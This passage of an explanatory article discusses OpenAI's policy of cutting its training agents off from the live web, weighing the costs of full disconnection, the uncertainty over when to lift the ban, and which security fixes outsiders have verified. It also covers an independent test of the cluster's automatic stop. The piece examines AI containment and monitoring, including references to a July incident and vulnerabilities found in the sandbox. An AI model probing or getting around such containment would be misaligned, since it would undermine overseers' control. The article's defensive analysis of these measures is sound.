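Adler's objection is convincing against full physical disconnection. If the example laboratory's researchers couldn't log in from their offices, they would have to move to the data centre or wait for somebody there to run their jobs. The objection is much less convincing against OpenAI's policy, which disconnects the agents from the live web but lets researchers work remotely. However, the remaining connections need constant defence, as OpenAI's own tests showed.

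A large laboratory can probably afford to store the copy of the web. A billion pages at 100 kilobytes each would take up 100 terabytes, no more than a large training dataset. Keeping the copy current and building realistic versions of applications that require a login will take more work. Models may also learn habits that fit the simulation but fail on real websites. OpenAI says live access isn't necessary for training, but it is unclear how much training offline affects the quality of the models.

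Full disconnection may still be justified for a small part of a cluster, such as the weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard. The example laboratory could keep its best checkpoint on a few disconnected nodes and let most research continue on the others. The reinforcement-learning team would benefit least, because its agents need the latest weights and a sizable run wouldn't fit on a few nodes.

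OpenAI has said it will keep the internet ban until its safeguards improve enough to justify wider access, but it has not said how much improvement would be enough. Competition could push it to decide too early that the safeguards are sufficient, especially if other laboratories keep training on the live web. Adler's doubt about a company acting alone therefore applies to this milder policy too.

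### Which fixes outsiders have checked

Outsiders have checked parts of OpenAI's work. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings about the July incident. JFrog, which makes the package software, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and test the patches. OpenAI's agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. Anyone with the right skills can inspect the fixes that OpenAI has contributed to open-source projects.

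The changes inside OpenAI's cluster are harder to verify. METR and Redwood Research said on 23 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. This suggests they had enough access to test it seriously, but Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

No outsider appears to have publicly confirmed that the two network layers are independent or that the automatic stop now works. OpenAI could let an evaluator choose a harmless run without warning, trigger a severe alert and time how long the cluster takes to stop every part of the job. The evaluator could publish the result without revealing how the sandbox works.
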